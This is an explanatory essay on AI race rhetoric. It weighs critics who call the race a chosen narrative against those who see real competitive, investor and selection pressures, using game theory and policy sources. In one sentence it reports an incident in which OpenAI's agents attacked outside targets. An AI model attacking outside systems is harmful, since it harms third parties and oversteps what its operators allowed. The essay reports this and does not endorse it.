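# Is the AI race a constraint or a choice? The critique of AI race rhetoric and the replies to it

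## What the dispute is about

People in technology and government often describe the development of artificial intelligence (AI) as a race, usually between the United States and China or among the handful of frontier firms, the companies that build the most capable general AI models. Many of them conclude that they have to keep up, whatever they would otherwise prefer, because a rival who did not slow down would win. Since about 2018, critics have objected that these speakers present a strategy they chose as one forced on them, avoid responsibility for it, and help bring about the race they describe. Others reply that competitive pressure exists whether or not anyone talks about it, and that it constrains even those who dislike it.

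In September 2026, journalists at the White House asked the US attorney general, Todd Blanche, about technology executives' warnings that AI could endanger national security. According to IANS's *US cannot lose AI race to China*, he replied, "We can't lose the AI race to China, right?" and added that people say so "because it's true". He also rejected the idea that his department should regulate or slow the technology.

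The following week Chris Hyams, a former chief executive of the job site Indeed, called the claim that any slowdown would cede ground to China "a self-serving con". In *The real AI threat isn't China, it's accelerationism*, Hyams (2026) blames the speed of AI development on accelerationism, a creed the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen defined in 2023 as "the conscious and deliberate propulsion of technological development". In his account, accelerationists chose this speed because they wanted it, and later cited China as a more popular argument for it.

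Hyams also has a side, as a board member of a super PAC (a US campaign-spending group) that supports AI guardrails. Motives are weak evidence here, since a person who profits from a claim may still be right about it, and Hyams also makes factual arguments. He notes that the administration that warns of China has reopened sales of Nvidia's AI chips there, and that Chinese companies own an estimated 5 percent of the world's AI computing capacity. Chinese labs also learn a good deal by distillation (training a model on the outputs of a stronger one), so he expects them to slow down if US firms do. Blanche could accept nearly all of this and keep his view, because someone afraid of losing the race would want to protect a large lead.

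### Three things "AI race" can mean

Part of the dispute comes from the phrase "AI race", which people use to mean a way of talking, a pattern of behaviour or a structure of incentives.

The race narrative, or race rhetoric, is any description of AI development as a contest that someone will win and others will lose. Blanche's remark is an example. In an actual race, actors speed up mainly to get ahead of each other, whatever they call it. Two firms could race without saying so, and a government could proclaim a race and then do very little about it. The structure of rewards is what each actor stands to gain or lose by going fast, given what the others do. A race can happen even without a real reward for winning, because people may compete for a prize that doesn't exist.

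Katja Grace, who writes for the research project AI Impacts, holds roughly that last view. In *AI as a Trojan horse race* (2026), she grants that the companies say they are racing and plainly act as if they were, but denies that "going fast is clearly good, even selfishly" for them. She admits that this sounds odd, like pointing at chess champions in fierce play and saying that it isn't a chess tournament. If she is right, the race is a mistake rather than a trap, because a company could stop on its own without losing by it.

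James Lewis of CEPA, a Washington think tank, accepts that the US and China compete over AI but denies that they are in an arms race. He thinks the competition is mostly commercial, with dozens of private companies after revenue and market share. There is also no agreed way to measure who is ahead in AI, as there was in earlier arms races, when rivals could count battleships or missiles. Lewis says that people in more than one camp use race rhetoric. Some use it to press for more spending or to criticize those in office, while others, who want caution, use it to win support for measures against some risk.

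Some writers accept one part of the race rhetoric and reject another. Beall (2025), testifying before a committee of the US House of Representatives, urged America to deregulate, accelerate and "dominate", but said that the race for superintelligence (AI that far exceeds human abilities) "cannot be won – only survived". He suggested that a treaty might be necessary. A commentary from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, accepts the rivalry but denies that it has "a clear end point". Its author doubts that the first country to reach superintelligence would gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to dominate all rivals, because Chinese labs would probably follow closely, much as other states followed the US in building nuclear weapons.

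Dave Karpf, a longtime critic of technology executives' manifestos, concedes the most to the view that the race is a constraint, though he still sides with the critics. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) describes a few companies "in an outright race to win market share" and agrees that commercial incentives drive it. But he writes that "nothing about the AI future is inevitable", because regulation changes what the market rewards. So real market rewards may push everyone towards speed even if people created those rewards and can change them.

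### Two games with different remedies

Race rhetoric usually rests on an argument about strategy, even when the speaker doesn't state it. Sharma and Monalisa spelled out the argument in *Are Tech Companies Gambling With Human Safety in the Race for AI?*, after the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 with a public warning about the industry. A firm's leaders may see that haste is dangerous and still press on, because they expect their rivals to keep going if they slow down. Every firm can then believe that it is acting responsibly, even though the race as a whole is reckless. This is a collective-action problem, in which each actor's best individual move leads to a result that all of them like less than one they could reach together.

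Game theorists model such problems with small tables. Suppose two labs, A and B, must each choose, without knowing the other's choice, whether to slow down and make their systems safer or to race ahead. Each lab ranks the four possible outcomes from 4 (best) to 1 (worst). These are only ranks, so a 4 isn't necessarily twice as good as a 2. Each cell lists A's rank first and B's second.

In a prisoner's dilemma, each lab likes best to race while the other slows down:

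| | B slows | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A slows** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If lab B slows, lab A gets 4 by racing and 3 by slowing. If B races, A gets 2 by racing and 1 by slowing. So A does better by racing whatever B does, and the same reasoning applies to B, which has the same ranks. Both race and end with 2, although both would have had 3 if they had slowed down together.

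In an assurance game, also known as the stag hunt, each lab likes best that both slow down. Perhaps each thinks that arriving first at a system it cannot control would be a poor sort of victory:

| | B slows | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A slows** | 4, 4 | 1, 3 |
| **A races** | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

Now A does best to slow if B slows (4 against 3), but still does best to race if B races (2 against 1). Its choice therefore depends on what it expects B to do. Both labs slowing and both labs racing are stable outcomes, in that neither lab would want to change its move alone. The labs can stay stuck racing for years even though each would prefer that both slow down.

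The tables differ only in which outcomes get the 4 and the 3, but that swap changes what could end the race. In a prisoner's dilemma, a promise to slow down isn't enough even if both sides believe it, because a lab that fully trusts its rival still gains by breaking its own word. Something has to make racing less attractive, such as a law with penalties or a treaty with inspections and sanctions. In an assurance game, a lab that trusts its rival doesn't want to cheat, so the obstacle is a lack of good grounds for trust.

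How good those grounds must be depends on the size of the stakes, which ranks alone don't show. Say that A puts the probability that B will slow down at *p*. Slowing is A's better bet when

*p* × (A's gain from a joint slowdown over racing alone) > (1 − *p*) × (A's loss from slowing alone instead of racing alongside B).

If being left behind is nine times as bad for lab A as a joint slowdown is good, A has to be more than 90 percent sure that lab B will slow down before doing so itself. So even if both labs want to slow down, a 10 percent doubt about each other can be enough to stop them.

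Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has suggested both kinds of remedy. In January 2026 he worried that AI companies might save money by removing the filters that stop their models from helping with biological weapons. He called this a possible prisoner's dilemma and said that defence might ultimately require government action. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi, quotes the passage in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, a long and mostly critical reply. In September Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, proposed that each frontier firm give outside evaluators employee-like access, so that others could verify whether it keeps its safety commitments. Anthropic committed to doing this without waiting for its rivals. This kind of verification is the remedy for an assurance game. It would also help in a prisoner's dilemma, but someone would have to punish the firms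 that evaluators caught breaking their commitments.

Much race rhetoric amounts to a claim about which payoff table applies. When President Trump says that "whoever wins AI wins" (reported from Reuters by Kumari, 2026, in *AI slow down*), he ranks winning alone as the best outcome, as in the prisoner's dilemma. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* summarizes a formal model from KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute that covers both situations. In that model, a bigger prize for the winner leaves less room for agreement.

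Rivals may also rank the outcomes differently. Mint's *China also thinks AI could kill us* (2026) reports that some engineers at leading Chinese labs regard an existential threat as a distant concern. Those labs trail the American ones by months or more, by their own researchers' estimate. Suppose A ranks the outcomes as in an assurance game and B ranks them as in a prisoner's dilemma. B races whatever A does, and A, able to work this out, races too. One player who would rather win alone is enough to undo a joint slowdown, and merely suspecting a rival of that preference can also undo it.

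### The security dilemma

Suspicion can also grow out of steps meant only as protection. In a security dilemma, one state's defensive steps look threatening to another, whose response leaves both less secure. The same can happen between neighbours. One of them, nervous after a burglary in the street, buys a large dog and fits cameras that happen to cover next door's windows. The other feels watched and gets cameras and a dog of his own. Both now feel less safe than before, though neither meant the other any harm.

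US limits on the sale of advanced AI chips fit the pattern fairly well. Amodei defends them as a way to keep China's government from building tools of repression and conquest. At a national AI conference in July 2026, Xi Jinping said that AI must always remain under human control and called on countries to oppose "placing one country's security over that of others", which Mint reads as criticism of the chip policy. Even a proposal for restraint can look hostile. Qi (2026), in *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*, reports that Chinese experts think the Americans who want to slow down and those who oppose a slowdown both aim to contain China. Qi writes for the *Global Times*, a state-run newspaper, so the article is better evidence of the message Beijing wants to send than of what its officials privately believe. But the experts' view has some basis, since Amodei's September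 plan is meant to gain time for safety work without giving up the American lead.

### Naturalizing

Critics of AI race rhetoric object to what is best called naturalizing, which means presenting the result of human decisions as if it were an outside fact that nobody decided. A shopkeeper does this in a small way when he tells a customer that prices have gone up, though he changed the labels himself. He may have had little choice if his suppliers charged him more, and what he says isn't exactly false. But it leaves out his own part in the increase, and with it the question of whether he could have done anything else.

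Freese (2026), in *The Race Nobody Voted For*, argues that talk of an AI race also leaves out who is making the choices, and that its reasoning is circular: "we have to race because there is a race". Technological development "is not weather", she writes, since investment, ownership, regulation, procurement and political choices all shape it. Amodei (2026), in his January essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, describes a rite of passage "both turbulent and inevitable" and says that humanity is "about to be handed almost unimaginable power". He doesn't say there who is handing over this power, though he runs one of the companies trying to build the technology. He also calls the idea of stopping or even substantially slowing the technology "fundamentally untenable", which Mowshowitz took as a commitment to keep racing.

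In January Amodei treated slowing AI development as untenable, but by September he was writing "We must slow the pace". In a sequel dated November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), he writes that AI's risks "depend heavily on the choices made by the people who build it". He attributes the change to new facts, chiefly faster progress and an incident in which OpenAI's agents attacked outside targets, so it is not necessarily an admission that he was wrong before. The pacing he now wants does not mean a halt.

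Critics charge that race rhetoric makes a choice look like a fact of nature. How far that charge applies depends on the game the labs are playing. In a prisoner's dilemma, each lab chooses only its own move, so no lab chooses the bad outcome, though each contributes to it. A 2026 opinion piece in Common Dreams, a progressive US news site, insists that every decision to advance AI is "a political decision". That may be so, but it leaves open what a lab would lose by deciding otherwise. Karpf's argument is harder to answer because it concerns the people who can change the payoffs, such as legislators, who aren't bound by the labs' incentives.

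### How the race narrative began

Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces American fears of losing an AI race with China to 2017, when China's cabinet, the State Council, published its New Generation AI Development Plan. The plan aimed to make China a world leader in AI by 2030, and US technology and defence circles noticed immediately. In a sponsored article in *The Atlantic*, the defence contractor Booz Allen and the think tank CSIS described a contest at least as consequential as the space race. That September, Vladimir Putin told Russian schoolchildren that whoever leads in AI will rule the world. Lewis echoes this line when he denies that the nation that dominates AI will be "the ruler of mankind".

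The race story also had commercial uses from the start. Transformer cites a *New Yorker* report that Sam Altman of OpenAI told US intelligence officials as early as 2017 that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions in government money to keep pace. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that matches humans at most cognitive work.) One official later concluded that the claim was "just being used as a sales pitch".

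Criticism followed within months. *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2018) examined the risks of both the race narrative and an actual race. Foreign Policy's *The Algorithms of August* (2018) accepted that an AI arms race was coming but disputed that it would be a duel between the United States and China. It argued that AI is more like electricity or the combustion engine than a weapon, so there would be many races among many countries. It also noted that North American companies had invested some $15 billion to $23 billion in AI in 2016, more than ten times what the US government spent on its unclassified AI programmes.

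In July 2025 the Trump administration published an action plan called "Winning the AI Race", which opens by saying that the United States is "in a race to achieve global dominance". *The Myth of the AI Race*, in Foreign Affairs, responded that neither the United States nor China can achieve such dominance. When the plan came out, Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America, was at an AI conference in Shanghai. Transformer reports that a Chinese participant there complained that the opening line made things very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety guardrails. If the complaint was accurate, it shows how talk of a race could start to become self-fulfilling, because declaring a race in the United States weakens the people in China most likely to slow their own side. However, this is a single remark, reported at second hand.

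## The case that race talk turns choices into necessities

The complaint that Samm Sacks heard in Shanghai bears on one step of a longer argument. Critics of race rhetoric seldom write the argument out in full, but most of them rely on some version of four premises:

1. The companies and governments that say they must keep up have had other options.
2. Race language hides those options from listeners, and sometimes from the speakers themselves.
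3. Hiding the options moves responsibility away from the people who chose and on to "the dynamics" or "the competition".
4. People who believe the language act on it, and so bring the race about.

Whether the actors had other options is mostly a question of fact. It depends on what a lab would have lost by releasing a model six months later, or what a government would have lost by regulating one, and nobody can rerun the year to check. But the question is also partly about words, because someone has to decide how bad an option can be before it stops counting as one. In the ordinary sense, a man who hands over his wallet at gunpoint has no choice, though he could refuse, while a shopkeeper who would lose a tenth of his customers by closing on Sundays does have one. Most of the disputed decisions fall somewhere between these cases, so two people could agree on every fact about a lab's position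 and still disagree about whether it "had to" release.

The claim that race language hides options is about the meaning of "race", which suggests a finish line, a winner, and a rule that whoever slows down loses. In Lawfare, critics of the frame grant that American superiority in AI brings some marginal benefits, but complain that race talk treats them as "categorical imperatives". With most technologies, officials weigh a rule's burdens against the harm it would prevent. In a race, a rule that slows the runner looks wrong before anyone has weighed it. Researchers could study how many listeners reason this way by describing the same bill to two groups, once with the word "race" and once without.

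The premise about responsibility combines a factual claim with a moral one. Audiences may blame a chief executive less after hearing that competition forced his decision. Whether they should is a moral question that surveys can't settle, and it remains open even for someone who agrees with the critics about everything else.

The claim that people bring the race about by acting on race talk is causal, and it is the hardest to establish because the talk and the racing tend to increase together. In 2017, China published its AI plan and Americans began to speak of a race with China within months of each other. A critic needs some way to tell whether the talk caused people to hurry or resulted from it.

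### False, self-fulfilling or self-serving

Critics often make three charges at once against the race narrative: that it is false, that believing it makes it true, and that it serves the people who repeat it. Verity Harding, DeepMind's first global head of policy and now director of the AI & Geopolitics Project at Cambridge University, makes all three. In an essay quoted in Computer Weekly's *Martha Lane Fox and other experts see AI arms race as damaging*, she denies that AI has a finish line or a point after which one nation has won. In a WIRED interview, *This Former DeepMind Exec Thinks the AI Arms Race Could End in Disaster* (Khalili, 2026), she warned smaller countries against accepting that two superpowers are running the whole race: "By believing it to be true, you make it true." She also called the major labs complicit, because talk of an arms race "accrues power to them".

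The first two of these charges are hard to reconcile. Robert Merton, the American sociologist who named the self-fulfilling prophecy in a 1948 essay, defined it as a false belief that provokes behaviour which makes it true. His example was a sound bank that fails because a rumour that it is insolvent makes depositors rush to take out their money. If race talk has produced a race in this way, a person who says in 2026 that there is a race is right. A critic who makes both charges has to explain when the narrative is false, or what it is false about.

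One way is to apply the claims to different times, as Merton did. The narrative could have been false in 2017 and become true since. But this weakens the critic's case. In Merton's example of a bank run started by a false rumour, proving the rumour baseless doesn't reopen the bank, and a depositor who ran on the second day was sensible to do so. If the race is now real, how it began may show who is to blame, but it doesn't show that a firm could safely drop out today.

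A critic can also accept the race narrative for some actors and reject it for others, as the Cambridge economist Diane Coyle does in the Bennett School of Public Policy's *The AI Arms Race and economic security* (2026). She writes that the leading American and Chinese companies are in "something close to a zero-sum game" over market share, and that it is tempting but misleading to see nations as being in the same contest.

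Or the race narrative may be right about what people do but wrong about what they will gain. This is close to Katja Grace's view, and it fits Harding's remark about the finish line. It is probably the easiest position for a critic to hold, but the critic must then show that being ahead in AI brings little advantage, which many people dispute.

The charge that race talk serves its speakers doesn't depend on whether the talk is true. Harding separates two groups who turned AI into a contest between the West and China. Some sincerely believed that the technology was dangerous, or would be in the wrong hands, and that democracies should therefore control it. Others opposed regulation and found China a convenient "bogeyman". The charge of self-interest fits the second group much better than the first, though both use the same words.

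*Mainframes*, a 2020 study from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, examines descriptions of AI as a competition in more than 4,000 English-language articles that Reuters, *Defense One* and *Foreign Affairs* published between 2012 and 2019. It sorts each use of phrases such as "arms race", "Sputnik moment" or "battle for talent" by whether it was meant to explain the state of the world, motivate a change in it, or criticize the frame itself. Most were meant to explain, although the shares meant to motivate and to criticize grew. In the United States, the people who most often used the frame to motivate change came from the technology sector, the Senate and the Department of Defense. Abroad, they came from the French and Russian governments.

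These findings give the critique mixed support. Most of the speakers who used the race to motivate had budgets or laws to argue for, much as a suspicious reader would predict. But if most uses were explanations, then most race talk in those years wasn't a sales pitch, at least on its face. A critic might reply that naturalizing works best in explanations, because a reporter who mentions "the AI race" in passing gives readers no claim to dispute. The study also ends before the chatbots of 2022 and the newspaper advertisements and white papers in which, Transformer reports, technology companies now promote the race with China.

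### What Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh argued

In a paper written in November 2017, Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh warn that both the race narrative and an actual race could lead to corner-cutting on safety and governance and raise the risk of conflict.

Either harm can come from the narrative alone. A lab that wrongly believes its rivals are about to release will skip tests as readily as a lab that is right, and a government that wrongly believes it is falling behind may take risks to catch up. An actual race makes these harms last longer. A mistaken lab can go back to testing once someone corrects it, but a lab with real competitors close behind will keep facing the same pressure, however well informed it is.

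Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh concede that the rhetoric "also reflects real shifts in strategy", a point later critics don't always repeat. Industry research groups were competing for a limited pool of talented researchers, and states such as China were announcing ambitious goals for global leadership. So the rhetoric was responding to conduct as well as shaping it, and the strong claim that rhetoric created the race from nothing was already hard to defend at the end of 2017. But the two shifts they mention fall short of a race, because an announced goal is itself partly rhetoric, and firms can compete for the same engineers without building anything faster.

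Because they believe language matters, they consider how AI researchers could respond and look for other ways to describe the rush towards powerful AI that would encourage collaboration. The political economist Elinor Ostrom's studies of how communities share scarce resources bear on the separate question of whether a better description helps people cooperate.

### An arms race, or only a race

The charge that the narrative is false has received the most careful work, much of it about the word "arms". Heather Roff wrote in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* in 2019 that the arms race framing "misrepresents the competition going on among countries". She accepts here that countries compete and disputes only the description. CSET cites her for the related point that the arms race narrative obscures which uses of AI deserve priority.

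Paul Scharre, an analyst at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, made the case in more detail in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (Scharre, 2021). He starts from a definition that the political scientist Michael Wallace proposed in 1979. For Wallace, an arms race requires two or more nations of roughly comparable strength, with closely entangled foreign and defence policies, whose military spending grows abnormally fast at the same time. Their competition, not domestic politics, must cause the growth. Military budgets normally grow by 4 to 5 percent a year after inflation. In an arms race they grow by more than 10 percent, and sometimes by 20 or 25.

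Scharre thinks the United States and China arguably meet the conditions about comparable strength and entangled policies, but that AI doesn't meet the one about spending. Bloomberg Government estimated that the US Department of Defense spent $5 billion on AI research and development in fiscal year 2020, about 0.7 percent of a budget of more than $700 billion. Wallace's test concerns growth, and a small item can grow very fast, but Scharre's argument still holds. Doubling the department's AI spending within a year would have added only 0.7 percentage points to the growth of its whole budget. In an interview with Rodriguez, Scharre put AI's share of the budget at roughly 1 percent and called the rivalry an "adoption competition" over which side's military can learn to use the technology.

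Scharre's conclusion does not rule out an AI race. He says that nations "may very well be in a technology race" to adopt AI across their industries, and he leaves out private investment because most of it has nothing to do with weapons. Schmid, Diehl and Reuter (2025) make the same distinction in *Das gefährliche Bild des „KI-Wettrüstens“* ("The dangerous image of the 'AI arms race'"). They argue that the arms race metaphor distorts how AI develops, and they propose the term "geopolitical innovation race" instead. These arguments therefore do little to rebut a chief executive who says that his firm must keep up with another firm, because he never claimed to be in an arms race in Wallace's sense.

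Scharre concedes more to the other side than his headline suggests. He thinks the security dilemma describes military AI better than an arms race does, and his example is speed. In 2016 Robert Work, then the US deputy secretary of defense, asked what America should do if a rival handed its decisions to machines that were faster than people, even if the decisions were bad. If each side automates to keep up, commanders may lose control of a war that neither side wanted to fight that way. High-speed trading has similarly contributed to sudden crashes in financial markets, but a regulator can halt trading for everyone, and nobody has that power over states. Scharre admits that biologists would call this pattern an arms race, like the one in which predators and prey drive each other to run faster.

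In Foreign Affairs' *Killer Apps* (2019), he wrote that the real danger for each country was that "the perception of a race" would lead everyone to deploy unsafe systems, not that the country might fall behind. The 2021 article supports this with the V-22 Osprey, a military aircraft that crashed four times during development, killing 30 US servicemembers. Under schedule pressure, the programme ran only 33 of 103 planned tests of one aerodynamic hazard, and that hazard later caused a crash that killed 19. The case shows that skipping tests can be deadly. It is weaker evidence that race talk leads to rushing, because the programme's manager blamed a funding deadline, not a foreign competitor.

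Unlike critics who talk about blame, Scharre doesn't accuse officials of using the race as an excuse. He wants the United States to keep competing in AI while it tests its systems properly. He advises governments to avoid claims of an "AI arms race" because other governments might hear them and cut corners.

He also quotes a well-known example of this language from people who were trying to prevent an arms race. In 2015 a group of AI and robotics researchers warned in an open letter that if any major military power pushed ahead with AI weapons, a global arms race would be "virtually inevitable". The researchers may have been right about how other countries would behave, but their wording presents those countries' decisions as an automatic result of the first country's choice. It shows how easily even opponents of a race can make it seem inevitable.

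### AGI as the reason that ends discussion

In a 2025 analysis, the AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical of the AI industry, blames much of the appearance of necessity on a different source, talk of artificial general intelligence (AGI). It argues that this talk lends a "veneer of inevitability" to the whole subject, by suggesting that if one company doesn't achieve AGI another will, and gives governments an excuse to "sit on their hands" while existing systems affect their citizens. The institute calls AGI "the argument to end all other arguments", meaning a goal so abstract and absolute that it takes priority over every other goal by default.

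The institute's example is Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, who dismissed the climate costs of AI on the grounds that people aren't set up to coordinate on climate change. He concluded that the world should build more data centres, since AGI has the best chance of solving the problem. Schmidt treats a failure of cooperation as a permanent fact about human beings, and then as a reason to build faster. This is a fairly pure case of naturalizing, and it involves no rival.

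The institute also accuses people whom Scharre and Cave would probably count as allies, saying that those who warn most loudly of existential risk have done as much as anyone to speed the industry along. It argues that by describing AI as all-powerful, they encourage adoption and strengthen the idea that America must keep such tools away from China, which has supported stricter export controls. The institute doesn't measure this effect. Some investors plausibly took warnings that AI could end the world as a sign that it must be worth a lot, but such warnings have also moved people to demand regulation.

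Part of the institute's case is out of date. It cites a March 2025 survey of nearly 500 AI researchers, of whom 76 percent thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely to produce AGI. AI systems have improved a great deal since then, so the survey should carry little weight in 2026. But the institute's complaint about priorities doesn't depend on the survey. Even if AGI is close, a government still has to decide what to do about electricity prices or automated welfare decisions in the meantime.

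A deeper objection is that inevitability may be more than a veneer. In a 2015 article, *On Technological Determinism*, the political scientist Allan Dafoe observed that scholars mostly used the phrase "technological determinism" to dismiss other people's arguments, but he thought the idea was partly worth keeping. Economic and military competition can push societies along fairly fixed paths, he argued, because groups that refuse a powerful technology tend to lose ground to groups that adopt it. He added that people who stress choice may also be right, depending on the scale one looks at. A single firm has a good deal of freedom in choosing a launch date, but over fifty years and dozens of competing states, individual refusals may hardly alter the direction. AI Now's argument is about what governments do this year, and at that scale it is largely compatible with Dafoe's.

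### The Cambridge essays

The most recent critics admit more readily than earlier ones that competition exists, and they argue mainly that the race narrative makes itself true, rather than that it is false. In June 2026 Harding's project published *Reimagining the AI Arms Race* (Harding, Turobov and colleagues, 2026), an anthology of essays by academics, diplomats and former officials. A news brief of the same name from the Bennett School of Public Policy (2026) summarizes their shared view that the arms-race frame is powerful less because it is accurate than because it can become self-fulfilling, by narrowing the political choices that seem available.

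Harding holds that competition between nations is inevitable and that the arms race framing makes it worse. Leaders who believe in a life-or-death race with no known finish line, she writes, will follow one rule: "don't slow down, and don't help anyone else speed up". She recommends the space race as an alternative model, in which diplomacy brought a dangerous rivalry under a framework of rules. But as Lawfare notes, the Trump administration's action plan uses the same precedent to urge Americans to win the AI race "just like we won the space race", so the comparison evidently doesn't settle the matter.

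Her claim about leaders has a well-known precedent in international relations. Many scholars held that anarchy, the absence of any authority above states, forces states to look after themselves and distrust each other. In a 1992 article, *Anarchy Is What States Make of It*, Alexander Wendt replied that anarchy alone does not force them to do either. Canada and Cuba both lack a world government to protect them, but they see American military power differently because Canada has learned from past dealings to treat the United States as a friend and Cuba has learned to treat it as an enemy. On this view, two states can talk and act themselves into a race that their situation never required. Wendt also warned that people cannot always easily undo what they have made. Once states expect hostility from each other, any single leader faces that expectation as a fact and may get hurt by ignoring it.

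Lawrence Freedman, a historian of war, similarly argues from the historical record that states can end up locked in competitions driven as much by domestic pressures as by any real geopolitical need. By Wallace's definition, the part of a military build-up that comes from domestic pressure wouldn't count as an arms race. Freedman's point matters to the critique because a government that speeds up to please its voters or defence contractors, and then cites a foreign rival, has given the wrong reason. Its position may be no easier than if the rival were the real reason, since a politician may find it harder to defy his own party than to wait for a foreign power.

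Coyle and Aleksei Turobov, who leads the project's research, are more concerned with the countries that race talk leaves out. Coyle argues that the metaphor harms "middle powers", the countries other than the United States and China, because it makes an interest in AI look like picking a side. She also writes that leaving technology to the market is as much a policy choice as directing it.

Turobov (2026), in *Beyond the AI arms race*, supplies the collection's main new evidence. His team analysed 1,041 policy documents from nine major international bodies, including the UN, NATO and the African Union. They found similar aims, such as accountability for automated decisions and data protection, pursued by different methods, rather than the split along US–China lines they had expected. For example, the Southeast Asian association ASEAN wants institutions to tell citizens when AI affects a decision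 about them, while the Pacific forum APEC relies on human officials who keep the final say. This is good evidence that a two-player picture misses a lot of what governments do about AI. It is much weaker evidence about the race itself, because none of these bodies builds frontier models, and a government can sign a statement on accountability while subsidising faster AI development. Turobov accepts that competition is real and will continue.

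The contributors don't all agree about the race metaphor. Anne Bouverot and Martin Tisné, envoys for the 2025 Paris AI summit, reject it altogether. Taro Kono, a former Japanese foreign minister, warns from his country's experience that middle powers lose influence if they grow complacent about technological change. His warning fits awkwardly with the rest, because a country that fears losing its place to others who are moving faster is in much the situation people mean by a race, even if nobody uses the word.

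### When the description is accurate

One objection is that a description can be accurate and still serve as an excuse. A driver stopped for speeding may say that everyone on the road was doing ninety. The officer can't refute him by pointing out that he has a motive to say so. But even if the claim is true, it doesn't show that he had to do ninety himself.

The objection weakens the case of critics who stop after showing that somebody is using the race as an excuse. If rivals really are speeding up, "we are in a race" is true, whoever says it. But the objection also weakens the defenders' case, because they still have to show that "others are speeding up" leads to "therefore we must". Whether it does depends on which strategic game they are playing, and calling it a "race" doesn't settle that.

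It also means that critics have to restate their claim about hidden options. They have to argue that race language, though true, misleads by what it leaves out, as the shopkeeper does when he says that prices have gone up. Every description leaves something out, so they also have to show that the omission matters. A fair test is to put the missing part back. A company could say, "We are in a race, which we joined in such a year because we wanted the market, and we would lose about this much by slowing down." The critics have a point if the company's argument for speed then sounds much weaker, but if it sounds just as good, the omission was unimportant.

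A company that passes the test would have shown that its choices were at least partly constrained, though not that pressure excuses those who yield to it. Companies are the actors most likely to pass, since even Coyle, a critic of the arms race metaphor, grants that they are in something close to a zero-sum game.

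## The case that the race is real and binds those in it

When a chief executive says "we have to keep up", the strongest version of her claim is that if her company slows down alone, it will lose customers, money and staff to rivals who don't, and the technology will arrive at almost the same time anyway. On this view, she is free to slow down, but doing so would hurt her company badly and change very little. People who hold this view point to several separate pressures, most of which would exist even if nobody had ever used the word "race".

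### How the pressure works on a company

Suppose two companies sell similar AI systems, and one of them holds back a better model for six months of safety tests. Its rival has the better product during those months, so some customers switch. The cautious company can win them back on release day if changing supplier takes an afternoon, but many will stay with the rival if they have built its model into their own products. The customers are also under pressure to use AI. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside (2023), in *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, compare a business that declines to use AI with a clothing company that still uses manual looms.

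Investors can pressure a company to keep pace even before it loses customers. Training a frontier model costs a great deal before the model earns anything, so a company usually pays for its next model with money from investors who hope for future sales. If the company announces a slowdown, those investors may fund a rival instead, and the company may be unable to afford its next model.

Hendrycks and colleagues use OpenAI as their example. Its founders set it up in 2015 as a nonprofit, "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". In 2019, needing capital to keep up with better-funded rivals, it adopted a structure that allowed investors a capped profit. Some of its safety-minded employees later left and founded Anthropic, which began with safety research and then came to believe in the "necessity of commercialization". (In 2026 Anthropic also dropped a pledge to pause development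 if its safeguards fell short.)

Two organisations whose founders meant to resist commercial pressure both gave in to it. The pressure worked on them because they had decided to build frontier models. A university group content to study smaller systems didn't need billions of dollars. A company has to raise money, and then sell something, if it wants to stay at the frontier, and executives tend to leave out that condition. Many of them would add that if they left the frontier, somebody less careful would take their place, which is the replaceability argument.

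Researchers also tend to go where the most capable systems and most computing power are. When a company falls behind, some of its best people leave for the leader, which then pulls further ahead. The leader's products may widen the gap as well. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported in January that AI was doing 90 percent of the programming for Anthropic's products, including its own AI. If better models help a company build the next model faster, a six-month delay could eventually leave it more than six months behind.

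Intelligence Rising, a role-playing game in which players act as governments and AI companies, offers some evidence of how people behave under these pressures. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws lessons from 43 games. The companies generally ended up racing each other, and they stressed safety to governments but often gave it a low priority internally. All the players tried to accumulate researchers, computing power and data. They usually cooperated only after a government stepped in, and deception was common even after they reached an agreement.

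This evidence is weaker than the number of games makes it look, because the findings rest on the recollections of three facilitators. The designers also built race-like conditions into the game, so it isn't surprising that players raced. The gap between what the companies told governments and what they did is more informative, since the game presumably didn't require it.

### When faster companies replace careful ones

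These pressures all work by influencing someone's decision. Hendrycks and colleagues describe another process that would operate even if no executive gave way. They borrow it from the biologist Richard Lewontin, who held that natural selection occurs wherever individuals differ, pass on their characteristics, and spread at different rates. They argue that AI development meets these conditions because developers build systems with different features, base new models on successful ones, and imitate their rivals' models.

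If nine of ten equal-sized companies are careful and grow by 10 percent a year, while the tenth is careless and grows by 50 percent, the careless company will have about 71 percent of the market after ten years, even though no company has changed its habits. Persuading the nine to stay careful would do little to prevent this.

The result depends entirely on whether carelessness leads to faster growth. The historical cases that Hendrycks and colleagues cite are mixed on this point. Ford, facing foreign competition in the 1960s, planned to design and build the Pinto in only 25 months, and its fuel tank could explode in a rear collision. A jury later found the company liable for deaths and injuries. Boeing hurried out an updated aircraft to compete with Airbus, and two crashes killed 346 people. Both companies lost heavily because of their haste, so courts and customers do punish carelessness,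 but the punishment came after people had died, while the reward for speed was immediate. A late punishment would be of little use if an AI system could do irreversible damage.

### How the pressure works on governments

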